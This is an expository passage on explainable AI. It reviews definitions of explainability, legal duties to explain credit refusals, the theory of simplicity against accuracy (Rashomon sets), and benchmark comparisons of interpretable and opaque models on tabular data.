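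Moshkovitz and colleagues consider three objections to putting definitions first. The first is that existing methods may be so poor that researchers should discard them rather than build theory on them. The second is that quick experiments may help practitioners sooner than foundational work. The third is that agreement may emerge from practice, as it did in deep learning, where methods worked well before anyone could explain why. They reply to the third objection that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, the accuracy of predictions on shared benchmarks, and that explainability has none. This is a good reply, but it does not show that definitions must come first, because user studies could provide part of the missing measure. Few of the papers report a user study.

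Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, asked experts what "explainability" and "interpretability" mean. They contacted 94 experts on explaining models that process text, and between December 2023 and September 2024 they interviewed 15 experts, some from this group and some from outside it. Seven of the 15 said that the two words were interchangeable, while the others distinguished them. Ten tied explainability to a model's outputs, "regardless of the model's inner workings and process", as one put it, and ten tied interpretability to the inner workings. So at least two of the seven who called the words interchangeable also tied explainability to outputs.

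The interviewees agreed more about what they wanted. Across different fields, they said that a useful explanation reflects what the model really does and is easy to understand. Most thought shared definitions were important, and 11 of the 15 found current methods insufficient for their goals. Dhaini and colleagues add that people in industry used simpler and more consistent terms than academics did. That comparison is weak because it includes only five or six academics, and the paper gives the number of industry experts as ten in one place and nine in another.

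The lender's scorecard is both interpretable and explainable as the majority use the words, since a clerk can follow its workings and account for any score. It is interpretable but falls outside explainable AI as Moshkovitz and colleagues use the terms.

### What counting words can show

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 articles that reported user studies and counts the keywords in their definitions of "explanation", "explainability" and "XAI". "Understand", "user", "system", "model" and "decision" were common in definitions of all three terms. "Transparency" and "trust" were typical of definitions of XAI, while "justification" and "causality" were typical of definitions of explanation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that all three terms concern helping users understand systems and their decisions, and that "explainability"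 links the other two.

This is evidence against the most extreme version of the critics' claim. If "explainability" were ambiguous in the way "bank" is, its definitions would fall into groups with little vocabulary in common. The finer differences are less reliable. "AI" appears 45 times in the definitions of XAI, which is unsurprising because the term contains it. "Recommendation" is one of the two most frequent keywords in definitions of "explanation", but Zhang and colleagues also used it as a search term to find articles.

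Researchers can also use the same definition and mean different things. Two may both define explainability as helping a user understand a model, while one means that the user can predict its outputs and the other that she feels satisfied with its reasons. A paper may also omit a definition because its readers already agree on one, which is why cardiology papers seldom define "heart". So counting missing definitions cannot show whether explainability has an agreed but unwritten meaning or is ill-defined, the two possibilities Lipton raised.

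A more direct test would be to give several researchers descriptions of the same ten systems and ask which ones are explainable. How much they agreed would be better evidence of a shared concept than a common definition in their papers, and they could share the concept even if none of them could define it. Moshkovitz and colleagues, Dhaini and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues did not run such a test. The interviews come closest, since the interviewees disagreed about how two words are related, but they did not classify the same systems.

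### Official definitions and the refused applicant

Anyone can run a small version of this test on official definitions by applying them to the same case. Suppose the lender uses its hundreds of trees and tells the refused applicant only, and truthfully, that she would have got the loan with slightly lower debts. A second lender uses the short scorecard and prints the whole formula on its refusal letter.

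The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published at least two definitions of explainability. Their *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020) defines it as the "level of understanding how the AI-based system came up with a given result", and interpretability as the level of understanding how the underlying technology works. Most of the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed drew a similar distinction. The definition of explainability does not specify whose understanding counts or what level is sufficient.

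*Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), written by a different ISO/IEC subcommittee, defines explainability as a property of a system that enables "a given human audience" to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour. The introduction notes "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and adopts "explainability" as an umbrella term, so that companies can use the document whichever word a regulation contains.

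*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for NIST, the US standards agency, sets out four principles. The first, which a system must meet to count as explainable at all, is that it supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. This principle does not require the reasons to be correct or intelligible. The second is that the intended recipients understand the evidence or reasons, and the third is that these correctly reflect how the system works. The fourth, which NIST calls knowledge limits, is that the system operates only within the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough. For example, a program that classifies birds should not name a species when someone shows it an apple.

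DARPA, according to Gunning and Aha, defines an explainable system as one that can explain its rationale to a user, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and help the user understand how it will behave in future.

| Definition | Trees with the letter about debt | Scorecard with the whole formula |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, 2020 | Low: she learns what would reverse the result, but not how the trees reached it | High |
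| ISO/IEC, 2025 | Arguably yes for the applicant, no for an auditor | Yes for anyone who can follow the sum |
| NIST, first principle only | Yes | Yes |
| NIST, all four principles | No, unless the system also recognises cases it cannot score reliably | No, for the same reason |
| DARPA | No | In part: she can work out future scores, but learns nothing about the model's weaknesses |

The lender that uses the trees could truthfully call its system explainable under NIST's first principle, although the system does not meet DARPA's definition. The scorecard's failures are more surprising, since it is about as readable as a model can be. An applicant who has never borrowed has no missed payments and no debts, so he scores at least 100 and gets the loan, although the lender knows almost nothing about how he handles credit. The formula includes no warning about this for the clerk. NIST and DARPA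 count such warnings as part of explainability, but neither ISO/IEC definition includes them.

Some of these differences are easy to resolve. The 2025 ISO/IEC definition gives a clearer answer once someone names the applicant or the auditor as the audience, so that part of the problem arises because the word's meaning is relative to the audience. The disagreement over knowledge limits comes from ambiguity, because NIST includes a separate property under the same word, and naming an audience does not make the scorecard better at recognising unusual applicants.

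Researchers are still trying to write a definition that everyone could use. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, compare four definitions of an explanation from software engineering. One requires the information to make any representative of the target group understand the matter, while another requires only that it contribute to the recipient's understanding. If the letter about debt helps only half of refused applicants understand the refusal, it meets the second definition but not the first. Leue and colleagues choose the weaker wording, defining an explanation as information that contributes to a target-group representative's understanding of something, in a given context and for a given goal.

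Anyone who uses this definition has to name the group, the subject, the context and the goal, which would prevent many misunderstandings. But an explanation only has to "contribute" to understanding, so even "We use a computer model that considers your debts" meets the definition, because it helps an applicant understand a little. Leue and colleagues propose adding the correctness and quality of explanations to the definition. This partly addresses the problem, but requiring correctness wouldn't exclude the sentence about debts, which is correct.

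### What the law requires a lender to explain

A US rule requires lenders to give specific principal reasons when they refuse credit. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, point out that a lender may not simply tell an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score. They argue that the rule therefore prohibits using any opaque model whose main factors the lender cannot isolate.

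The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a broader scope. Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22 adds safeguards, including the right to have a person intervene and the right to contest the decision. A right to "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble. According to Chung and colleagues, some scholars inferred a right to have individual decisions explained. Others replied that a recital cannot create duties that the articles leave out, so people could demand only a general account of how the system works.

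The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that a trade secret protected the rest. In 2019 an Austrian federal court found this insufficient. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce that decision, then concluded that the company had met its obligation, although it had told her nothing more.

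She took the matter to a Vienna court, which appointed an expert. The expert wanted the company to disclose the data it had used about her, its mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the information.

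According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court ruled in February 2025 that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of her personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how much different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Giving her only an algorithm is not enough, because that is not a concise and intelligible explanation. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

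Dun & Bradstreet produced the score, but the phone operator refused the contract. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that an earlier judgment, SCHUFA (2023), covers this arrangement. Under that judgment, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from whoever uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision about a person. The explanations must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm her health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where other EU law does not already provide it. The Act lists most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

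Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing other parts of the Act, including the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Because Article 86 depends on that classification, such a postponement would make it unclear when the article takes effect in practice.

| Rule | What the organisation must explain | To whom |
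|---|---|---|
| US credit law | The specific principal reasons for a refusal | The applicant |
| GDPR, Article 15, after C-203/22 | Which personal data it used, and how | The person the data describe |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The person affected |

A list reading "missed payments, time in job, debts" would probably satisfy US law, which does not require the lender to explain how each factor counted against our applicant. It would probably not satisfy the GDPR, because it would tell her which data the lender used but not how it used them. The letter about debt gives her the sort of information that the CJEU suggests, but it leaves out her missed payment, which counted most against her in the comparison with an average applicant. That omission makes the letter a poor statement of principal reasons in the United States and an incomplete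 account of her data in Europe. A printout of every tree would omit nothing, but it would fail in Europe because she could not understand it.

If a loan officer genuinely weighs the score against other evidence before refusing the applicant, the decision may no longer be automated in the GDPR's sense. Article 86 of the AI Act could still apply, because it covers human decisions based on a system's output. But the Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so Article 86 would cover a lender that trained its decision trees on past loans but not one that wrote its scorecard by hand.

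### Definitions tied to a purpose

A defender of explainability can reply that courts and standards bodies do not need researchers to agree. They can choose an audience and a purpose, and define the word, or something close to it, to suit them. The CJEU did this when it ruled that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. That purpose fairly clearly explains why "equal weighting" was inadequate, since the woman could not have used it to find an error in her data or argue that the company had treated a fact wrongly. Chung and colleagues, who are sceptical of explainability in general, call the US credit rule "effective and practicable", though only because it covers a narrow activity.

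The Austrian dispute shows the limits of this reply. The federal court and the city council applied the same words, "meaningful information about the logic involved", to the same disclosure and reached opposite conclusions. The CJEU's ruling narrows the room for disagreement, but lawyers can still argue about its own vague terms, such as "sufficiently concise and intelligible", and about "clear and meaningful" in Article 86. Courts can work with such terms because they have the authority to settle hard cases, and later courts can follow their rulings. Researchers have no such authority, so two laboratories can use different definitions indefinitely.

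The reply therefore works for one regulated decision at a time. Chung and colleagues doubt that US legislators can write a separate rule for each use of AI as quickly as new uses appear. A legal definition also cannot support general claims about explainable AI. A study comparing the accuracy of interpretable and opaque models should still class a lender's trees as opaque, even if they come with letters that satisfy the CJEU.

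Legal compliance may also be a poor measure of what people understand. Chung and colleagues fear that companies will treat explanation as "box-ticking" and that legal thresholds will replace scientific ones. A judge can read a letter and decide that it is intelligible, but a judge who regularly handles credit disputes is not a typical applicant. To learn whether the letter achieves the purpose that the CJEU set, someone would have to give it to refused applicants and see whether they can identify a mistake in their own data.

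## Mathematical arguments about simplicity and accuracy

A law that made lenders use short scorecards would not reduce accuracy if scorecards predicted defaults as well as models that combine hundreds of decision trees. Many researchers assume that scorecards cannot. They can test part of this assumption mathematically by separating what must be true for any dataset from what depends on the particular dataset.

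### Breiman's dilemma and DARPA's chart

The statistician Breiman (2001) made the best-known statement of the accuracy trade-off, the claim that making a model interpretable lowers its predictive accuracy. He described two cultures of modelling. Most statisticians assumed a formula for how nature produces the data and then estimated its parameters. A newer community of computer scientists, physicists and engineers treated nature as a black box and cared only about predicting new cases. Breiman sided with the newcomers and accepted what he saw as the resulting loss of interpretability, writing, "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors." He called this the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler is better.

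His main evidence came from random forests, which train 50 or 100 decision trees with some randomness in each and combine their predictions by vote. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. As an example of how interpretable a single tree can be, he described showing Colorado judges one about delays in criminal cases. Afterwards he heard one judge say he had always known one district was slow. Forests made fewer errors than single trees on all ten of his datasets, but the gap varied a great deal. The forest's error rate was 3.4% against the tree's 12.4% in recognising letters of the alphabet, and 24.2% against 25.3% in predicting diabetes.

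The trees in this comparison all came from CART, a program that Breiman and others published in 1984. CART chooses one question at a time by a rule of thumb and does not search for the best tree overall. Rudin (2025) objects in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman mistook the failings of CART for failings of trees. Breiman's other example of a simple model was a linear one, in which risk has to rise or fall steadily with age. A generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per input, can let the risk of reoffending fall with age and then level off, and people can still read each curve from a plot. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, made a similar point in a published comment on Breiman's essay, reporting that a large scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an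 exception.

DARPA's chart made the same idea popular in explainable AI. It places types of model by accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at one extreme and decision trees at the other. Rudin correctly objects that the chart has no data behind it and no units on its axes, but DARPA did not claim otherwise. In slides from the programme's industry day, which DARPA (2025) keeps online, the label on the horizontal axis includes the word "notional". The accompanying text is more open to criticism. The agency's 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, states that there "is" an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability, which Gunning and Aha later softened to "seems to be". Neither passage cites a measurement. The chart therefore shows what DARPA believed, and DARPA did not think the trade-off was fixed, since it launched the programme to reduce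 it.

### Why a larger class fits at least as well

There is a sound argument for a trade-off, and it needs no data. A model class is the set of all models that a training algorithm may choose from. Single trees are a subset of sums of several hundred trees, because a sum in which all but one tree award zero points is just a single tree. Call the smaller class F₁ and the larger class F₂, and let L̂(f) be the error of model f on the training records. Then

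lowest L̂ in F₂ ≤ lowest L̂ in F₁

because the best model in F₁ also belongs to F₂, and a search of F₂ can always fall back on it. The same reasoning applies to L(f), the error on all future cases. So restricting a class can never improve the best model in it.

A lender, however, does not get the model that is best on future cases. It gets f̂, the model that did best on the records it happens to have. Let L* be the lowest error that any rule could achieve with the available inputs. The error of f̂ then has three parts:

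L(f̂) = L* + (lowest L in the class − L*) + (L(f̂) − lowest L in the class)

The first bracket is approximation error, which arises because the class cannot express the best rule. The second is estimation error, which arises because the lender learns from limited data. Enlarging the class cannot increase approximation error and may reduce it, but it usually increases estimation error, because with more candidate rules, one is more likely to fit chance patterns in the records.

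Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, use a standard bound that shows how the size of the class matters. If a class contains |F| models and there are n training records, then with probability at least 1 − ε no model's true error rate exceeds its training error by more than

√((ln |F| + ln(2/ε)) / 2n)

For a lender with 8,000 training records and ε = 0.05, this comes to 3.3 percentage points for a class of a million models and 12 points for a class of 10¹⁰⁰ models. A hundred times as many records would cut both figures to a tenth. These are worst-case limits, and the actual losses are often much smaller.

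Two hypothetical cases show how the balance between simplicity and accuracy can favor either one. In the first, the labels are so noisy that no model could be right more than 75% of the time. In the second, the labels are clean and there is plenty of data.

| Case and model | Ceiling | Approximation loss | Estimation loss | Accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels, complex model | 75% | 0 | 3 | 72% |
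| Noisy labels, simple model | 75% | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Clean labels, complex model | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 99% |
| Clean labels, simple model | 100% | 9.9 | 0.1 | 90% |

In the noisy case, the complex model would still perform better on the training records, as the inequality implies, but worse on new ones. In the clean case, the simple model has almost no estimation loss, but this helps little when its class cannot express the right rule.

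In the noisy case, the simple model can be more accurate when data is limited, but this advantage disappears with enough data. If a hundred times as many records cut the estimation losses to 0.3 points for the complex model and 0.1 for the simple one, their accuracies would be 74.7% and 73.9%. The trade-off therefore still exists when data is noisy. With unlimited data, the simple model would be less accurate by its extra approximation error, which is one point here.

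The calculation also assumes fixed inputs, but people can improve them. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Engineers noticed problems in the data because they could read the simpler models. Correcting these problems improved accuracy more than any change of algorithm did, because better inputs lowered L*. This is an advantage of readable models, although anyone could then train an opaque model on the corrected data.

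### Many good models, some of them simple

The main mathematical argument against the trade-off starts from another of Breiman's observations, that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Given 30 inputs, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of them for a linear regression, and many of the resulting formulas usually fit within 1% of the best. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Breiman saw it as a reason to distrust conclusions about nature drawn from a well-fitting formula, since another formula that fits equally well may lead to different conclusions. Semenova and colleagues use it to argue that accurate simple models often exist.

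They define the Rashomon set of a class F as every model whose training error is within a margin θ of the lowest:

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }

If the lowest error is 27% and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the class with an error of 28% or less.

Intuitively, if a class has many good models, some of them should be simple. Suppose 1% of the complex models are good and the simple models are a random sample of 500 from the complex class. The chance that the sample misses every good model is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Semenova and colleagues prove a result of this kind but call the setting artificial, because nobody chooses simple models at random. The simple models might all predict badly.

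Their more useful theorem relies on an assumption about distance instead of luck. The distance between two models measures how much their outputs differ, and a ball of radius δ around a model contains every model within distance δ of it. The theorem assumes that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within distance δ. The proof has four steps.

1. Choose models in the Rashomon set as centres, so that any two are more than 2δ apart and the ball of radius δ around each lies inside the set. Let B be the largest number of centres that fit.
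2. No two balls overlap. A model in two of them would be within δ of both centres, so the centres could be at most 2δ apart.
3. Every centre has a simple model within δ, so every ball contains a simple model.
4. Since the balls do not overlap, these are B different simple models, all of them in the Rashomon set.

The lender's scorecard, which adds three points for each year in the job, gives a small example. Suppose the complex class allows any number of points per year and the simple class allows only whole numbers, so every complex scorecard is within 0.5 of a simple one. If all values from 0.8 to 4.2 predict about equally well, three separate intervals of length 1 fit into that range, so the theorem guarantees at least three good whole numbers. There are actually four (1, 2, 3 and 4). If only values from 1.2 to 1.8 predict well, no interval of length 1 fits, and there is no good whole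 number.

The theorem also limits how far each simple model's error on new cases can differ from its training error. This limit depends on the complexity of the simple class, so the larger class's risk of fitting chance patterns in the training data does not apply to the simple models.

### How safe the assumptions are

The argument depends mainly on the assumption that every good complex model has a simple model close to it. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, defend this assumption by noting that shallow trees can approximate deeper ones and that any sum of boosted trees is equivalent to some single, deeper tree. But that single tree may be much too deep to read. Approximation also takes more pieces as the number of inputs grows. In one result that Semenova and colleagues list, a function of d inputs is approximated by N constant pieces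 on a fixed grid, and the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). Halving that error takes four times as many pieces with two inputs and 1,024 times as many with ten. Trees can do better than a fixed grid by placing their splits where they are most useful, but this does not guarantee that a tree with seven leaves lies close to every good model.

The theorem also assumes that a small change in a model causes only a small change in its error, at most K times the distance between the two versions. Plain error counts violate this assumption when a model outputs probabilities, because moving an applicant's estimated risk from 49% to 51% can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. Smoother measures of error can satisfy the assumption.

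This second assumption also fixes a gap in the published proof, which shows that the centres of the balls are in the Rashomon set, but not that the whole balls are. Without it, a simple model near the edge of a ball could fall just outside the set, though its error would still be no more than θ + Kδ above the lowest. With θ = 0.01, K = 1 and δ = 0.005, that limit is 1.5 percentage points instead of one, so the conclusion still holds with a slightly wider margin.

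Semenova and colleagues concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify across the methods and datasets people use. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that one class of models approximates another. Measuring the Rashomon set is harder, since a program can list every good shallow tree for a dataset but not every good neural network. Semenova and colleagues suggest an easier check, which is to run several standard algorithms and treat similar accuracy as a sign that the set is large. Similar accuracy is a sensible reason to start looking for a simple model, but finding several good models does not prove that the set contains a whole ball of them.

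### Noise as a source of good models

The theorem would matter little in practice if large Rashomon sets were rare. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that such sets are common in data about people because outcomes are partly random. For example, two borrowers may have identical records, but one defaults because she later loses her job.

Semenova and colleagues argue that noisy data leads analysts to choose simpler models. Noise makes the measured error of any model more variable. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, the variance per case is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475, and at 25% it is 0.1875. Error on the training records then becomes a less reliable predictor of error on new cases. The larger term in their bound on the gap between the two grows with the square root of the variance, so it roughly doubles between those two error rates.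 The analyst sees that her model does much worse on held-out records than on training records and switches to a simpler class of models. When Semenova and colleagues randomly flipped labels in four real datasets, the usual validation procedure selected shallower trees.

The last step is that good models make up a larger share of a simpler class. Semenova and colleagues found this pattern across 19 datasets. They also proved it for decision trees, assuming that the leaves of good trees classify a clear majority of their cases correctly and that enough of the inputs are useless. They argue that with so many good models in the simpler class, an even simpler good model is likely to exist.

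However, the share of good models can rise while their number falls. If a class of a million models has 10,000 good ones and a class of 10,000 has 500, the share rises from 1% to 5%. The packing theorem depends on how many separate balls fit among the good models, which cannot be determined from the share. In the same experiments, noise also reduced the best number of boosted trees, but a simpler model can still be opaque, as it would be if a lender went from 500 trees to 200.

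Semenova and colleagues have more direct evidence from tests that kept the class fixed. When they flipped up to a quarter of the labels in 12 datasets, the number of good trees of limited depth rose on average. This can happen because random flips shrink the differences in accuracy between models. If a share ρ of the labels is flipped at random, a model with accuracy A now scores ρ + (1 − 2ρ)A. At ρ = 0.25, the 99% and 90% models from the table would score 74.5% and 70%. The gap between them halves, so more models fall within any fixed margin of the best, but the remaining 4.5 points are still a trade-off. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments rather than tight theoretical bounds.

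A Rashomon set can also be large without noise. Rudin and colleagues cite MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with clean labels, on which almost any method does well because the digits are easy to tell apart. They add that the set is tiny when a complicated rule produces the labels without noise. This is the situation when someone fits a simple model to an opaque model's outputs, since those outputs contain no noise. A readable approximation of the lender's trees may therefore match them badly, even if a scorecard trained on actual repayments would predict as well as the trees do.

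### Loans, photographs and the next word

Rudin concludes that the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy disappears when outcomes are noisy enough to produce a large Rashomon set and simple models can represent the complex ones well. This conclusion does not generally extend to images and language. Rudin calls these problems non-noisy, because there is no randomness in whether a given photograph contains a chair, and accepts that very complex neural networks dominate them.

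Breiman's results partly fit this division. The forest was far more accurate than the tree on letters, which have nearly certain labels, but only about one percentage point better on diabetes, which is hard to predict from a few measurements. His data on types of glass fit less well, because both methods made many errors but the forest was still well ahead, with an error rate of 22.0% against the tree's 30.4%. With only 214 samples, the high error rates may come from a shortage of data as much as from noise, and an analyst cannot tell which from the error rate alone.

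Language is hard to fit into this division. Rudin defines a noisy problem as one in which the same input can have different outcomes. Language models learn by predicting the next word, and the same opening words can continue in many ways, so by this definition the task is noisy. Large networks are still much better at it than any model that fits on a page. Labels for medical images can also be noisy, because experts can disagree about the breast density that a mammogram shows, but nobody would expect a model that uses only seven pixels to do well. In both examples the assumption of a simple neighbour fails, however noisy the data are.

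Rudin and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that knowing noise is present is enough to determine, before seeing any data, whether simpler models will perform well. They suggest that policymakers could use this as evidence for requiring interpretable models by default in many high-stakes decisions. Rudin's earlier condition, structured data with naturally meaningful inputs, seems a better guide. Such inputs make it plausible that a simple model comes close to the best complex one, and noise and limited data then shrink any remaining advantage of the complex model. Loan records plausibly meet both conditions.

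### Finding the simple model

Proving that a good simple model exists does not give the lender a way to find it. If an analyst wants a list of ten if-then rules and has 100 possible conditions, she can choose and order the conditions in about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways, before deciding what each rule should predict. Semenova and colleagues note that finding the best sparse model, meaning one with few terms or rules, can be NP-hard. No known method solves NP-hard problems quickly in every case.

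Some real problems can be solved quickly even when the worst case is hard. Rudin describes CORELS, an algorithm that uses theorems to rule out huge numbers of rule lists without checking them. On records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, it found a list with three rules and proved in under a minute that no list did better on its combined measure of error and length. A newer algorithm took 8.1 seconds to find a tree with seven leaves for a set of credit records, according to Rudin and colleagues.

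The choice of algorithm can also make accuracy and interpretability appear to conflict. Rudin and colleagues report that CART rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon set, even after many runs on different samples of the data. A lender that tried only CART would find its single tree less accurate than a forest and might blame trees in general, as Breiman did. In practice, part of the accuracy loss that people attribute to interpretability comes from the difficulty of finding a good tree, which takes a harder search and the expertise to set it up. Rudin admits that many organisations have no analysts with that training.

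### What "simple" means in the theorems

These proofs use "simple" in a technical sense. Semenova and colleagues measure the simplicity of a class of models by the number of models it contains, the number of balls of a given size needed to cover it, or its VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that its models can label in every possible way. These measures describe the whole class, not the individual model that a clerk would read. A class of ten neural networks, each with a million fixed weights, is far simpler by count than the 140,000 regressions with five inputs, even though a clerk could work through any of the regressions but none of the networks.

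So the theorem applies to models that people understand only if someone first chooses the simple class on other grounds. The lender might choose scorecards with at most five whole-number terms. Rudin's standard is a model small enough to fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. If such a class approximates the complex one well and the Rashomon set is large, the theorem implies that the simple class contains accurate models. Experiments are needed to find out whether a clerk or an applicant can use those models correctly.

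There may also be many equally accurate simple models. If the lender finds 50 such scorecards, it might refuse our applicant mainly for her missed payment under one and mainly for her debts under another. Each scorecard would show accurately how its own score was calculated, but the reasons for her refusal would depend on which one the lender happened to pick.

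## Benchmark comparisons of opaque and interpretable models

A lender can measure how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by using an interpretable model by training a scorecard and an opaque model on the same past loans, then comparing them on loans not used to train either model. Benchmarks repeat this comparison on dozens of datasets. The results depend heavily on which interpretable and opaque models the researchers compare, and both kinds have improved a great deal since the debate began.

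### Short rules for reoffending and credit

Rudin's best-known example is the three-rule list for defendants in Broward County. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The list and COMPAS, a secret commercial score, were both right about two times in three. Courts therefore seem to have gained no accuracy by using a tool that defendants cannot inspect. But someone could train a better opaque model than COMPAS on those records, so the example does not show how well opaque models in general would do.

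Rudin's credit example is a fairer test, because researchers trained opaque and interpretable models on the same data. FICO published records of about 10,000 applicants for home-equity credit lines. A small decision tree and the best opaque models were all about 72% accurate.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recounts an earlier finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. Suppose that predicting repayment for everyone is wrong for 30% of borrowers, and that the best complex model is wrong for 20%. A simple model that achieved 90% of this improvement would be wrong for 21%, which is 1,000 more mistakes on 100,000 loans. Some lenders would accept those mistakes for a model they can read, and others would not.

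### Generalized additive models against common rivals

Recent comparisons use more flexible interpretable models, especially GAMs, which add up one curve per input. The most widely used modern version is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM). Like the lender's opaque model, an EBM adds up many small trees, but each tree uses only one input, so the trees that use debt add up to a single curve that the lender can plot. An EBM can also include terms for selected pairs of inputs, which people can view as heat maps.

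Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. Their extensive search for good settings took 68,500 runs, about 245 for each model on each dataset. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability for tabular data.

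A strict trade-off would mean that every gain in interpretability lowers accuracy, so a few datasets on which a GAM matches the best opaque model are enough to refute it. Opaque models could still be slightly more accurate on average. The study also has a possible bias, since Mathias Kraus, who co-wrote it, helped to develop IGANN, a GAM built from neural networks. It also predates the pretrained models that now lead the main benchmarks for tabular data.

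In January 2026, Billa and colleagues published a much larger study, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, which tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets in more than 700,000 training runs. It tested nine methods on 137 regression problems (predicting a number) and seven on 79 classification problems (predicting a category). In regression, the methods ranked in a clear order, with EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, at the top. In classification, the ranking changed from dataset to dataset, and measurable features of a dataset, such as its size or how evenly its cases were split between the classes, did not reliably predict which method would do best.

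The study shows that a lender classifying borrowers should try several interpretable methods before blaming interpretability for a poor result. An analyst who tries only one may overstate the accuracy gap between interpretable and opaque models, much as Breiman did with CART. The study includes no opaque models, so it cannot show how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable one.

Billa and colleagues also found that methods searching for a very small model, such as the best possible short tree, took significantly longer to train. They call this extra computing time an "interpretability tax". Not every interpretable model takes longer to train. In another benchmark, TabArena, an EBM with default settings trained in 4.7 seconds per 1,000 records, while CatBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, took 6.8 seconds.

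### The tabular leaderboards

TabArena is a public leaderboard to which researchers keep adding models. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) chose its 51 datasets from 1,053 in earlier benchmarks, rejecting the rest for reasons such as duplication, artificial data, very small size or the lack of a real prediction task. Most of the benchmark tests models with their default settings and up to 200 random alternatives, then reports results for the best setting and for a weighted combination of several.

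The comparison was fair to EBMs. Their developers chose the range of settings to search, and a few EBM training runs continued past the one-hour limit, which slightly improved their results.

*Beyond IID* (2026) introduced a companion leaderboard, BeyondArena, with 142 datasets. It includes harder tests, in which models must predict later events from earlier ones or make predictions for cases from a hospital or country absent from the training data. The leaderboard's only interpretable entries are linear models.

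Large pretrained tabular models now lead both leaderboards. Developers train a neural network once, usually on millions of artificial tables. A lender then gives it a table of past loans and new applications, and the network predicts the new outcomes without further training. These models are opaque in an unusual way, since an applicant's score depends on both the network's weights and all the past loans in the table. One recent example, Seldon, has 213 million parameters. Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports that pretrained models were still ahead of tuned combinations of trees in the official results of 16 November 2026.

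### From Elo ratings to errors

Both leaderboards rank models by Elo, a rating system from chess. Every dataset counts as a match between each pair of models, and the model with the lower error wins. If one model's rating is g points higher than another's, its expected chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(−g/400))

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the October 2026 results. On BeyondArena's 98 classification datasets, a pretrained model called Kumo-Tabular had a rating of 1,405, and the best linear entry had 949. The gap of about 457 points gives Kumo-Tabular a 93% chance of beating the linear entry on a given dataset.

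That win rate does not measure how much more accurate Kumo-Tabular is. A model that beat its rival on 93 of 100 datasets would have a 93% win rate whether its AUC on those 93 was 0.801 against 0.800 or 0.90 against 0.80.

TabArena's other main measure, improvability, does take the size of the gap into account. For each dataset it is

100% × (model's error − lowest error of any model) / model's error

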